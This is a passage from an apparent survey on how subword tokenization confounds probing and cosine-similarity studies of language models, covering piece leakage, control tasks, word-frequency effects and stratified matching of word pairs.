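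Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on natural splits in a more recent model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Defragmenting Language Models*. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they inserted vectors into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word. The tokenizer splits *Layla* into *L* + *ay* + *la*. The first-layer vector at *ay* produced *Lay*, and the fifth-layer vector at *la* produced *Layla*. They found the same gradual merging from the beginning of the word in several languages, including English and Gujarati. This agrees with the finding that longer words take more layers, although they do not report typical depths by piece count.

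The repetition test can miss words that the model has assembled. When Mehta and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, the output often contained unrelated text or the start of a reasoning process instead of the repeated word. For nearly half of the words in a Gujarati sample, this reasoning text appeared at some layer. The 22.6 percent of words that Kaplan and colleagues never recovered may therefore include some that Llama 2 had combined successfully. A model could also repeat a word from a vector that contains its spelling but little of its meaning, so passing the test doesn't show that a similarity score will reflect the word's meaning.

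## Can a probe score well by reading pieces instead of concepts?

A probe can score well without any word-level concept if the pieces of the words, or just the number of pieces, predict the labels. Researchers usually guard against memorization by testing the probe on words outside its training set. This doesn't rule out either possibility, because those words often consist of pieces that also appear in the training words.

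### Two routes to false accuracy

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell fruits from other things, and the tokenizer splits three of the training words into *goose* + *berry*, *cran* + *berry* and *mul* + *berry*, and a test word into *elder* + *berry*. The probe hasn't seen *elderberry* before, but with the last-piece readout, all four words have the same vector at the embedding layer because they all end in *berry*. The probe therefore has to give *elderberry* the same label as the other three. It would also label the fashion brand *Burberry* a fruit if the tokenizer split that into *Bur* + *berry*.

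This is piece leakage. Let $p$ be the share of held-out words whose last piece occurred in training with a label that is also right for them. If the probe guesses the rest among $K$ equally common classes, its accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K}.$$

As an illustration, with $p = 0.6$ and two classes, the probe scores 80 percent.

Part of this is real knowledge. A person seeing the word *cloudberry* for the first time would also guess that it was a fruit. But that knowledge is about the piece *berry*, and the probe's score doesn't show whether the model has combined *cloud* and *berry* into a word.

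Count leakage doesn't need any shared pieces. Suppose that 80 percent of the words in one class and 30 percent in the other are single-piece words, perhaps because the first class contains more everyday words. If the classes are equally large, a rule that assigns single-piece words to the first class and split words to the second scores

$$\frac{0.80 + 0.70}{2} = 0.75.$$

These figures are also only illustrative, but a linear probe could plausibly learn such a rule. With the last-piece readout, a single-piece word is represented by a piece that begins a word, and a split word by a piece that continues one. Downey and colleagues found that these two kinds of piece form separate groups in XLM-R's embeddings, and a linear probe can use that separation. In models that add a position vector to each embedding, a probe could also use the position of the final piece, which gives the piece count if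 all the words follow the same context.

### Why holding out words does not hold out pieces

Suppose $k$ words in a list end in the same piece, and the researcher assigns each word to the test set with probability $f$. For a held-out word, the piece is missing from the training set only if the other $k-1$ words are held out too. The chance that the probe has seen the piece is therefore

$$1 - f^{\,k-1}.$$

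When a third of the words are held out at a time, the chance that a test word shares its ending with at least one training word is 67 percent if one other word has that ending and 89 percent if two do. When a tenth are held out, the chance is 90 percent with only one other word. *SubTokenTest* (2026) holds out a tenth of its 39,831 English words. Its probe uses the vector at a word's final piece to predict how often each letter occurs in the word.

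*What do tokens know about their characters* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) shows how much a probe can gain from recurring pieces. In the main test, a probe received the embedding of one piece and predicted whether the piece contained a given letter. No piece occurred in both training and test, and pieces with the same dictionary form were either all in training or all in test. With embeddings from GPT-J, the probe's F1 score was 93.7 out of 100. A control probe instead received a fixed random vector for each piece, which identifies the piece but carries no information about its spelling. It scored 48.4, close to the chance level of 50.

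In a second test, the probe received two pieces and predicted whether the first was part of the second, as *ome* is part of *some*. This time only the second, longer piece was held out, so the first could appear in both training and testing. With random vectors, which only identify the pieces, the probe scored 70.0, 20 points above chance. Kaushal and Mahowald explain that some pieces, such as *en*, occur inside others far more often than longer ones such as *emies*, and the probe can learn this. With GPT-J's embeddings, it scored 86.6, which is 16.6 points higher than with random vectors.

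Leakage can also occur between variants of one word. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) probes Pythia-160M for 35 WordNet categories, using the vectors that the model uses to score possible next pieces. All the category members are whole words, but *dog*, *Dog* and *dog* with a leading space are separate vocabulary entries. In a random split, 37 percent of the positive test items had a variant in training. Keeping all variants of a word on the same side of the split lowered the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on members and non-members) from 0.874 to 0.841. Most categories lost little, but one with 24 entries from only 14 words fell to chance (0.5), so all of its earlier above-chance accuracy came from variants.

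A piece-disjoint split, in which no piece occurs in both training and test, directly addresses piece leakage. When the probe reads the last piece at the embedding layer, the split only needs to keep words with the same last piece on the same side. In later layers, the last position also contains information from the earlier pieces, so the split may need to keep those from appearing on both sides too.

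With the mean readout, every piece contributes from the first layer, and in models with causal attention the effect of a shared first piece can persist through every layer. But a strict split, in which the two sides share no pieces, is hard to build. *Berry* links *cranberry* to *gooseberry*, *goose* might link *gooseberry* to *goosebumps*, and a common ending such as *s* can link most of the list. The researcher then has to discard words until the two sides no longer overlap.

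### Letter probes in 16 models

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, provide a recent example of a careful probe study that still leaves piece leakage open. They tested 16 open models from seven families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on eleven letter tasks, such as naming a word's first or last letter. They wanted to separate what a model stores with a word from what it works out when someone asks. They therefore read the word's vectors in a sentence that asks nothing: *The word "cat" appears in this sentence.*

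Each task had 800 examples. Acharya and colleagues trained linear probes at 12 evenly spaced layers, including the embedding layer, and divided the examples into three folds so that no word appeared in both training and test. They compared the probes' accuracy with a floor, the best accuracy of simple predictors that use only surface properties of the word, such as its length or the set of letters in it. They excluded predictors that fully determine the answer.

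For the last letter, the last-piece readout scored on average 31 percentage points above the floor. About 73 percent of this advantage, or 23 points, was already present in the embedding layer. For a word's most frequent letter, 82 percent of the mean readout's advantage was already present there.

Acharya and colleagues conclude that the stored information is mostly a property of the pieces and that the model adds little to it. But they concede that part of the signal may reflect piece identity, because their folds hold out words and not pieces. This problem is worst for the last letter, since a word's last letter is always the last letter of its last piece. If a probe learns the right label for a piece, that label is also right for every other word that ends in it.

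How much this matters depends on how many of the words are split. Acharya and colleagues do not report that number, but their results suggest it is substantial. The mean and last-piece readouts use the same vector for single-piece words, so any difference between them must come from split words. The difference is large for the last letter, where the mean readout was 18 points above the floor and the last-piece readout was 31 points above it.

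Piece identity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Kaushal and Mahowald kept pieces apart in their main test and still found letter information in the embeddings. But as they point out, a probe could find many *y*s in that test by recognizing adverbs, because 85 percent of adverbs contain a *y*, compared with about 12 percent of English words. Grammatical properties alone predicted letters better than random vectors did, but they did not account for all the letter information in the models.

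The floor did reveal other shortcuts. In one task, the probe had to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. The examples were balanced by the correct count, so high counts came mostly from long words. Guessing from word length alone was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for always giving the most common answer. In the test with three worked examples in the prompt, only 2 of the 16 models beat the floor.

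Balancing length did not solve this, because the queried letter and the number of repeated letters still predicted the count. After Acharya and colleagues removed those clues too, 14 models beat the floor. But the floor's predictors do not include piece count, so it accounts for leakage from piece count only to the extent that length or letters correlate with it.

Acharya and colleagues found a second signal at the end of the prompt when it included a question about the letter. This signal grew with model size, but only in the later layers, while the information at the word itself did not grow reliably. Leakage is less likely to explain the growth because the comparison uses the same words with and without the question.

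### What memorization controls catch

Hewitt and Liang (2019) describe the best-known check on memorization in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and train a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, this probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

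They tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer barely improved the score on the real task but let the probe memorize far more of the control task.

Control tasks can also change the comparison between layers. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe had slightly lower accuracy (96.6 percent) but higher selectivity (31.4) than on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read there. High accuracy in an early layer is therefore weaker evidence that the layer encodes the concept than the same accuracy in a later layer.

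*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* still uses control tasks, reporting selectivity instead of raw accuracy when it tracks how well probes can read 12 properties during a model's training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes control tasks because it found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained model. A low control score can therefore mean that word identity is hard to read from the vectors, not that the probe is bad at memorizing.

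This objection especially matters for split words. At the embedding layer, the last-piece readout gives *cranberry* and *gooseberry* the same vector, so no probe can learn different random labels for them. Their shared piece lowers the control score but helps on the real task, because both words are fruits. Piece leakage can therefore increase selectivity and be mistaken for evidence of a concept.

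A control task that gives each word a random label cannot detect piece leakage when all the test words are new. Hewitt and Liang note that the control score cannot exceed the share of test items whose words occurred in training, plus chance on the rest. If none of the test words occurred in training, the control score stays at chance. In the earlier example, the real score would be 80 percent and the control score 50 percent, so selectivity would be 30 points even though the probe used only each word's last piece.

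*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the accuracy of a probe that looks up the words it has seen and guesses the most frequent label for the rest. The accuracy is 1 minus the product of the share of unseen words and the error rate of that guess. Applied to pieces, this is the leakage formula above. This suggests assigning the control task's random labels by last piece. In the example, a probe able to memorize pieces would then score 80 percent on the control too, and the selectivity would be 0.

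Another check measures memorization on the real labels. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) randomly splits the training sentences in half and trains the probe on the first half. It then compares test accuracy on words that occur only in the first half with words that occur only in the second. Neither group is rarer than the other, so higher accuracy on the first group indicates memorization.

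The paper tests part-of-speech probes on a Czech-to-English translation model. With fixed word embeddings and 50 training sentences, a linear probe was 98.5 percent accurate on seen words and 74.3 percent on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank from 24 points to 5. For vectors from the top of the encoder, which depend on context, the gap was 3 points with 50 sentences and disappeared with 30,000. The probe memorized words most when it used the fixed embeddings, which are the vectors most like a language model's embedding layer.

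Neither study could have encountered piece leakage, because ELMo builds its initial word vectors from letters and the translation model used whole words. The 2020 paper warns that its method covers only word-level memorization. The same comparison would work for pieces if researchers sorted held-out words by whether their pieces appeared in training.

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, address the related problem of test items that resemble training items. Their probe receives the embedding of one piece and is trained to spell that piece letter by letter. They held out 1,000 pieces for testing, trained on 32,000 others and tried two filters on the training set. The first removed the 20 pieces whose embeddings were most similar to that of each test piece. The second also removed pieces with the same dictionary form as a test piece, such as *dogs* if *dog* was in the test.

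| Embeddings | No filter | Similar pieces removed | Same dictionary form also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 31.8 | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 32.9 | 17.9 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-Base, whole words only | 43.0 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| CharacterBERT, whole words only | 28.2 | 12.9 | 12.9 |

The table gives the percentage of test items spelled exactly right. Random vectors scored 0 in every condition that Itzhak and Levy tested. The training set always had 32,000 items, so the drops are not due to less data. For whole words in RoBERTa-Base, more than three quarters of the score depended on similar items in the training set. Filtering also reversed the order of the last two models, putting CharacterBERT, which takes letters as direct input, ahead.

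These filters catch near-duplicates, which a random-label control would miss. Removing every item similar to a test item may be too strict, since it also removes examples a probe could legitimately generalize from. Applying the filters to whole-word vectors of split words would remove some words with shared pieces, but not necessarily all of them.

Random vectors are another common control, but they detect piece leakage only if each piece has the same random vector every time it occurs. The researcher can then combine these into word vectors with the usual readout and train the same probe. The word vectors contain information about a word's pieces but not its meaning, so any score above chance on held-out words measures leakage. Kaushal and Mahowald's control worked this way, which is why it could reach 70. If it had drawn a new random vector for every example, it would have stayed at chance.

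### Do separate words make control tasks unnecessary?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that a good train-test split can replace control tasks. They trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Probes at a word's last piece were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers, although the models often gave the wrong count. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer but fail to use it. This conclusion depends on whether the probes really read letter counts.

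Their main argument is that no word or token type in the test set appeared in training, so memorized labels don't help. They add that a split word's count depends on its combination of pieces, which doesn't recur, and that a letter count can't be inferred from a piece's identity alone. Finally, a linear probe without a constant term has little capacity to memorize.

The first argument is right about whole words. By Hewitt and Liang's reasoning, a probe would score at chance on a control task with labels assigned by word. But only one of the three settings Datta and colleagues used, the one that probes individual pieces, keeps the pieces in the training and test sets separate. The other two, which read the last piece of the word and the last piece of the prompt, keep only the words separate.

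In those two settings, the probe doesn't need to have been trained on the whole combination. Suppose the tokenizer splits *kindness*, *darkness* and *weakness* before *ness*. A probe trained to count the letter *s* in the first two could learn to associate *ness* with 2, and would then get *weakness* right. It would get *sadness* wrong, because that word has three, but it would still do much better than chance. Piece identity is uninformative only for pieces that were not in the probe's training data.

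Acharya and colleagues reply that they do not rely on this argument. They use folds grouped by word and a floor of surface predictors. The grouped folds give the same protection as Datta and colleagues' split, so they add only the floor. It may be needed here, because Datta and colleagues also sampled equal numbers of words for each count, as Acharya and colleagues did in their own task, where this design made length a clue. Neither study prevents training and test words from sharing pieces when it probes whole words, and Acharya and colleagues ran no random-label control.

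Datta and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from the setting where the probe is tested on pieces it did not see in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes on individual pieces were more than 90 percent accurate in the first layers. Individual pieces therefore appear to carry letter counts that a probe can read even when the piece is new to it, although the task may be easier for short strings. It is less certain whether the model adds these counts up across a word, because that claim depends on the settings where training and test words share pieces.

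### When splitting lowers the score

The same confounds can make a probe look worse than it should. Suppose all the training words are single pieces and half of the test words are split. In an early layer, the probe might be 90 percent accurate on single-piece words but no better than guessing on split words, whose last-piece vectors don't yet represent whole words. With two classes, its overall accuracy would be 70 percent. If the model has combined the pieces a few layers later, accuracy could rise to 90 percent. A researcher might conclude that the concept emerges between those layers, when the only change was that the model had combined the pieces of the split words.

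The classifier that Garí Soler and colleagues trained on BERT's single-piece words had this kind of mismatch. The artificial splits that Busigin and Pinter use would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could train a probe on intact words, then test it on held-out words in both intact and cut form, such as *table* and *ta* + *ble*. Since the test words are the same in both forms, any drop in score would come from the cut.

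A probe that relied on piece counts could also fall below chance, even if the vectors contained the concept. If 80 percent of one class and 30 percent of the other are single-piece words in training, but the shares are reversed in the test, a piece-count rule that scored 75 percent in training scores 25 percent in the test.

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, argue that ordinary tokenization hides what models know about sound. They trained probes to tell whether two words rhyme, using 200 rhyming pairs and 200 non-rhyming pairs. The two words in a rhyming pair never ended in the same three letters, which excludes easy pairs such as *procrastination* and *verification* and should also exclude most pairs that share a last piece. The researchers then put slashes between the letters so that the model received them one at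 a time. This raised the best accuracy across the tested layers from 66 to 79 percent in GPT-2 and from 80 to 85 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Liao and Shi's embedding-layer scores suggest that count leakage explains part of this gain. The probe receives only the vector at the prompt's last position, which at that layer cannot contain both words. With slashes, accuracy there was still 69 to 73 percent in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which add a position vector to each embedding, but only about 56 percent in Mistral and the two Llama models, which do not. The probe can infer the prompt's length from the position vector, so a difference in length between rhyming and non-rhyming pairs would produce this pattern. Their control, which uses random vectors drawn from a normal distribution, would not detect this.

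The Llama and Mistral results are therefore the better evidence that splitting can hide information. Their best scores rose by 2 to 5 points, although later layers could also compute the length. With ordinary tokenization, the Llama 3.1 probe was 72.5 percent accurate at the embedding layer, where it could not have compared the two words. Some of its accuracy probably came from recognizing pieces that were more common in one class than the other.

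## Is the cause the splitting or the rarity of split words?

Tokenizers keep common words whole and split rare ones, so a word's piece count partly reflects its frequency. Frequency also affects cosine similarity by itself. In BERT, rarer words score higher, and averaging a word's pieces also raises its scores. The high scores of BERT's split words could therefore come from the splitting, their rarity, or both. No published study appears to have measured how much each contributes.

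Splitting and rarity are strongly linked. Among SPLIT-SIM's pairs of single-sense nouns, the words in single-piece pairs are about 160 times as frequent as those in split pairs. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted first names in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and whether the model keeps it whole was 0.835 for BERT, 0.772 for GPT-2 and 0.630 for T5.

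A regression that includes both properties can still separate them, but less precisely. If two predictors have a linear correlation of $r$, the variance of each estimated effect grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2},$$

which is 3.3 when $r$ is 0.835. A researcher would then need more than three times as many words for the same precision.

A split word's own rarity can hardly matter at the embedding layer, because its vector there depends only on its pieces, and each piece's vector reflects every word that contains the piece. A rare word can consist of two common pieces. Its rarity becomes important in later layers, where the model has to combine the pieces into a word that appeared rarely in its training data.

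### The effect of frequency on cosine similarity

Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, measured the effect of frequency in BERT. They used sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context test and averaged the target word's vectors over the last four layers. For the 2,710 pairs in which the word has the same meaning in both sentences, their regression gives

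$$\cos \approx 0.895 - 0.0096 \log_2 f - 0.0022 \log_2 s + 0.056\,w + 0.008\,n.$$

Here $f$ is the word's frequency in BERT's training text and $s$ is its number of senses. The indicator $w$ is 1 if the word has the same form in both sentences, and $n$ is 1 if it is a noun. Each doubling of frequency lowers the cosine by about 0.01. Having the same form raises it by 0.056, about as much as a 57-fold drop in frequency.

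As a result, BERT's cosines understate the similarity of common words. Zhou and colleagues chose the cosine cut-off between "same" and "different" that best fitted the human labels. Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people labelled 54 percent as having the same meaning, but only 25 percent had cosines above the cut-off.

The regression has no term for piece count, so part of the frequency effect could come from splitting. That part is probably small, because counts by Garí Soler and colleagues imply that the lower-case version of BERT leaves both words whole in 94 percent of the pairs in this data.

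Frequency has a similar effect on pairs of different words. Zhou and colleagues studied word pairs with human similarity ratings and found that each doubling of the two words' average frequency lowered their cosine by 0.008, holding the rating and number of senses constant.

Their explanation is that a frequent word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took vectors from ten sentences and found the smallest sphere that contained them all. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.62 with log frequency. For one word in two contexts, the explanation nearly restates the result, since widely scattered vectors usually have lower cosines with one another. For different words, they offer a formal argument, but only in two dimensions.

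### Frequency and vector length

Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting*, suggest that vector length explains the low cosines between frequent words. In BERT's final layer, the length of a word's average vector has a correlation of 0.375 with its log frequency, or 0.170 for very common words such as *the*. They argue that longer vectors lower the cosine because its formula divides by length. But length alone can't change a cosine, because doubling a vector's length also doubles its dot product with any other vector. The extra length lowers the cosine only if it lies in directions the two vectors don't share.

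Their correction is still useful in practice. It multiplies each length by a factor that depends on the word's frequency, which roughly halves the rate at which cosine falls with frequency. On new sentence pairs, cosine identified 84 percent of same-meaning pairs with the correction, up from 75 percent, while precision fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The correction ignores piece count, so it may also absorb part of any effect of splitting.

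At the embedding layer, the relationship between frequency and vector length can be reversed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that frequent pieces have shorter vectors than rare ones. In GPT-2, Kamoda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.63 between a piece's frequency and the variance of the numbers in its embedding. This variance is closely related to the vector's length.

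The pattern doesn't always hold. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the model OLMo-1B early in training. In the version with a separate input matrix, embeddings had nearly the same length at every frequency. In the version that uses one matrix for input and output, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell.

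These differences affect the mean readout because longer vectors have more influence on an average. After centring, *marina* and *marinate* score 0.71 if the vectors for *marina* and *##te* are orthogonal and equally long. If the vector for *marina* is twice as long as the one for *##te*, the score rises to 0.89. The frequency of a shared piece can therefore change how much it inflates a similarity score.

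Making all the vectors equally long would solve this problem but would not remove all information about frequency. Kamoda and colleagues could still recover a piece's frequency after GPT-2's first rescaling step, which makes the lengths equal. A probe could use that information too.

### Balancing frequency in SPLIT-SIM

Garí Soler and colleagues repeated their ranking test with words of similar frequency, keeping only those that occur about 180 to 5,600 times per billion words (2.25 to 3.75 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). *Oatmeal* (3.37) is in this range, but *dog* (5.10) is far too common. The balanced set contains 13,175 pairs of single-sense nouns but only 387 pairs of single-sense verbs. The table gives $\rho$ for single-piece, mixed and split pairs, in that order.

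| Words | BERT | ELECTRA | XLNet | CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns, one sense | 0.52, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.53, 0.49, 0.48 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.49 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.47 |
| Verbs, one sense | 0.53, 0.39, 0.42 | 0.60, 0.31, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.46, 0.36 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.32 |
| Nouns, several senses | 0.39, 0.45, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.44 | 0.47, 0.48, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.46, 0.40 |
| Verbs, several senses | 0.46, 0.39, 0.39 | 0.46, 0.44, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.37, 0.35 |

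For single-sense nouns, BERT's $\rho$ is still 0.08 lower for split pairs than for single-piece pairs. Garí Soler and colleagues conclude that splitting harms the representation of many words even at similar frequencies. However, CharacterBERT, which doesn't split words, shows a drop of 0.05 on the same nouns and a larger drop than BERT on both kinds of verb. The balanced set is therefore much weaker evidence than the full set that splitting is part of the cause.

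Something else about the words that BERT splits may make them harder to rank, possibly their lower frequency. Among nouns with one sense, single-piece words still average 3.35 on the logarithmic frequency scale and split words 2.72, a fourfold difference.

But rarity alone doesn't seem to make rankings worse. Garí Soler and colleagues also divided each pair type into a rarer and a more frequent group. Among split pairs, $\rho$ was higher for the rarer group in 10 of 12 comparisons. They suggest that the surrounding sentences help with rare words, and that rare words more often have meaningful parts.

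The frequency counts could also understate the difference in exposure between split and unsplit words, because they come from a general word-frequency package, not from BERT's training text. A word that is rare in general English but has its own entry in BERT's vocabulary was probably more common in the text used to build that vocabulary. Two words with equal general counts may therefore have appeared unequally often in training. This could also explain CharacterBERT's drop, since both models learned from Wikipedia.

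Balancing frequency also supports the idea that mixed pairs do badly because their two words differ in frequency. For single-sense verbs in the full set, the frequency gap is 2.19 on the logarithmic scale in mixed pairs and 0.67 in single-piece pairs. In the balanced set, where large gaps are impossible, mixed pairs usually have a higher $\rho$ than split pairs. When Garí Soler and colleagues compared pairs of the same type with gaps above and below 0.25, the pairs with smaller gaps almost always had a higher $\rho$.

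Nouns with several senses also look less exceptional in the balanced set. The advantage of their split pairs over single-piece pairs disappears in three models and is only 0.02 in BERT, so much of it was probably due to frequency.

All these results concern rankings. Garí Soler and colleagues report cosine values only for the full set, so it is unknown whether split pairs still score higher at similar frequencies. As a rough estimate, the slope that Zhou and colleagues found for different words implies that a 160-fold frequency difference (7.3 doublings) would raise the cosine by about 0.06. By comparison, the averaging formula gives two unrelated two-piece words a cosine 0.17 higher than two single-piece words at BERT's embedding layer.

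Frequency's true contribution could be quite different, because the slope comes from the last four layers, while the SPLIT-SIM scores for these nouns come from layer 6. SPLIT-SIM also averages each word's vectors over ten sentences, which would reduce any effect of scattered vectors.

### First names

First names help separate the effect of splitting from the effect of frequency because they can replace one another in most sentences. Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit comments containing the name *Taylor* and replaced it with each of 3,757 names. They measured each name's self-similarity, the average cosine between its vectors in different contexts.

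Rare names were more self-similar than common names in all four models. The correlation between frequency and self-similarity was strongest in XLNet's first layer, at −0.763. In BERT it ranged from −0.598 to −0.693. Split names were also more self-similar than single-piece names. In BERT's second layer, split names averaged 0.926 and single-piece names averaged 0.863.

Averaging can't have caused this difference, because Wolfe and Caliskan joined the piece vectors of a split name end to end instead of averaging them. Splitting could still raise self-similarity, since the pieces of a name always appear next to one another and part of each piece's context is therefore the same in all 1,000 comments. Wolfe and Caliskan report the effects of frequency and splitting but never include both in one analysis, so either effect could account for much of the other. Computing the correlation for single-piece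 names alone would show what frequency does without splitting.

They also reported that rare names changed more between the embedding layer and later layers, and concluded that the models had overfitted to the few training contexts in which these names appeared. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, withdraws the result about change between layers. The code had transposed the matrices before comparing them, and after the correction the change had no demonstrable correlation with frequency. The erratum does not affect the self-similarity results, but it weakens the case for overfitting.

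An and Rudinger tested how names affect a model's answers. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and three piece counts (one, two or three). They put the names into millions of multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as *violent*. This gave each name a profile of 736 error rates.

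To compare two groups, they averaged three random profiles from each and assigned every name to the closer average. Accuracy would be about 50 percent if the model treated the groups alike. For BERT, it was close to 100 percent in nearly all comparisons, including those between groups that differed only in race, only in gender or only in piece count. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker.

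This design separates piece count from race and gender, but not from frequency. An and Rudinger counted how often 608 names appear in Wikipedia and a collection of books, and found that most single-piece names were more frequent than split names. A difference between one-piece and two-piece names could therefore come from frequency. Comparing two-piece with three-piece names is safer because their frequencies were similar. But the design measures a pattern of wrong answers, so even this comparison doesn't show whether splitting raises cosine similarity.

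Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, built 200 pairs of names matched for frequency. In each pair, one name is a single piece in Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral-3-3B, and the other is split into two or three pieces in all three models. The paired names also have similar lengths and the same typical gender and race or ethnicity.

They put each name into prompts about fellowships, hiring, medical assessment and lending. At a middle layer, they read off the probabilities that the model gave to a set of adjectives and weighted each adjective by how strongly it expressed the quality in question, such as competence. On 100 pairs that they had not used to set up the measure, single-piece names scored higher on all four tasks, with average differences of 0.051 to 0.131. (The weights run from −5 to 5.)

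Most of this difference came from Qwen, where it ranged from 0.154 to 0.366. In Llama it was at most 0.026, and in Ministral it was negative for lending. The effect of splitting, if splitting is the cause, varies greatly between models.

The frequencies in this study are the numbers of Florida voters with each name, which can differ from how often the name appears in training text. *Hope*, for example, is also an ordinary word. Strings with a vocabulary entry in three different tokenizers tend to be common in text, so the single-piece names probably appeared more often in training than the names they were paired with. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in training, and they do not claim that splitting caused the differences.

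### Comparing pieces near the vocabulary cutoff

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using the order in which BPE adds pieces to its vocabulary. The last pieces added before the vocabulary is full are nearly as common as the first ones left out, but the model receives the added pieces whole and the left-out ones split.

Let $k$ be a piece's place in this order, $K$ the cutoff and $Y$ the average log probability that the trained model gives to the piece's characters. Lesci and colleagues fitted

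$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid k] = f(k) + \psi\,[k \le K],$$

where the bracket is 1 for pieces in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The smooth function $f$ captures gradual changes along the order, including changes in frequency. A sudden jump at the cutoff, $\psi$, is the effect of having a vocabulary entry.

In a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 32,000 pieces, having its own vocabulary entry raised a string's natural log probability by 2.88, making the string roughly 17 times as probable. In models with 850 million parameters, the increase was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. The effect in the 57-million-parameter model fell sharply at the start of training and then slowly grew, so further training did not remove it.

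This is good evidence that splitting affects probability independently of rarity, but not that it affects similarity. The estimate also applies only to strings near the cutoff, many of which are fragments rather than words.

The same design could test whether splitting raises cosine similarity. If it does, scores should jump at the cutoff, with pairs of strings just outside the vocabulary scoring higher than pairs just inside it. The researcher would need to know which pieces the tokenizer would have added next. Developers rarely publish this, so Lesci and colleagues had to train their own tokenizers and models.

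## How should words be matched for a fair comparison?

A concept can appear to raise similarity scores just because its words have more pieces than other words. Suppose a researcher compares pairs of diseases (within-concept pairs) with pairs that combine a disease with something else (between-concept pairs). Suppose also that the words in each pair have either three pieces each or one piece each, that no words share a piece, and that meaning has no effect on the scores. With BERT's baseline, the averaging formula gives 0.70 for two three-piece words and 0.44 for two single-piece words.

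| Pairs | Share with three pieces each | Share with one piece each | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the concept | 70% | 30% | 0.622 |
| Between concepts | 30% | 70% | 0.518 |

The concept appears to raise similarity by 0.10, although meaning plays no part. The false effect is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in scores:

$$(0.70 - 0.30) \times (0.70 - 0.44) = 0.104.$$

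Comparing pairs only with others that have the same piece counts removes it. If $k$ stands for a combination of piece counts (a stratum) and $w_k$ for its weight, the stratified difference is

$$\Delta = \sum_k w_k\left(\bar{s}_k^{\text{within}} - \bar{s}_k^{\text{between}}\right).$$

Here both strata give a difference of 0, so $\Delta$ is 0 whatever the weights. If meaning added 0.05 to every within-concept pair, the pooled averages would differ by 0.154, while $\Delta$ would be 0.05. A real effect of 0.10 could also disappear from the pooled averages if the between-concept pairs had more pieces.

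Shared pieces cause the same problem. Suppose every word has two pieces, and 20 percent of within-concept pairs but only 2 percent of between-concept pairs share a piece. After centring, pairs that share a piece score 0.5 and the rest score 0, so overlap alone makes within-concept pairs score 0.09 higher on average than between-concept pairs.

### Keeping only single-piece words

The simplest control is to drop every word that the tokenizer splits into multiple pieces. Two different single-piece words have the same piece count and cannot share a piece, so neither effect can distort the comparison. Averaging a word's piece vectors also gives the same result as using only the last one. The remaining words can still differ in frequency, and any conclusion is limited to words common enough to have their own vocabulary entry.

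If a test uses only words that are single pieces, the number of words left depends on the tokenizer. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, studied how repeating a noun in a prompt changes the probability that a model gives it later. Wang started with 261 nouns, balanced for frequency and concreteness, and kept those that were single pieces. This left 258 nouns for SmolLM2, 182 for Phi-3.5-mini, and about 168 that were single pieces in all the models. No Chinese candidates were left for the multilingual model XLM-R.

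These losses are small because Wang chose nouns that were likely to be single pieces. Wang acknowledges that the filter excludes many words found in ordinary text. The filter can also upset a list's balance, since it tends to remove rarer words.

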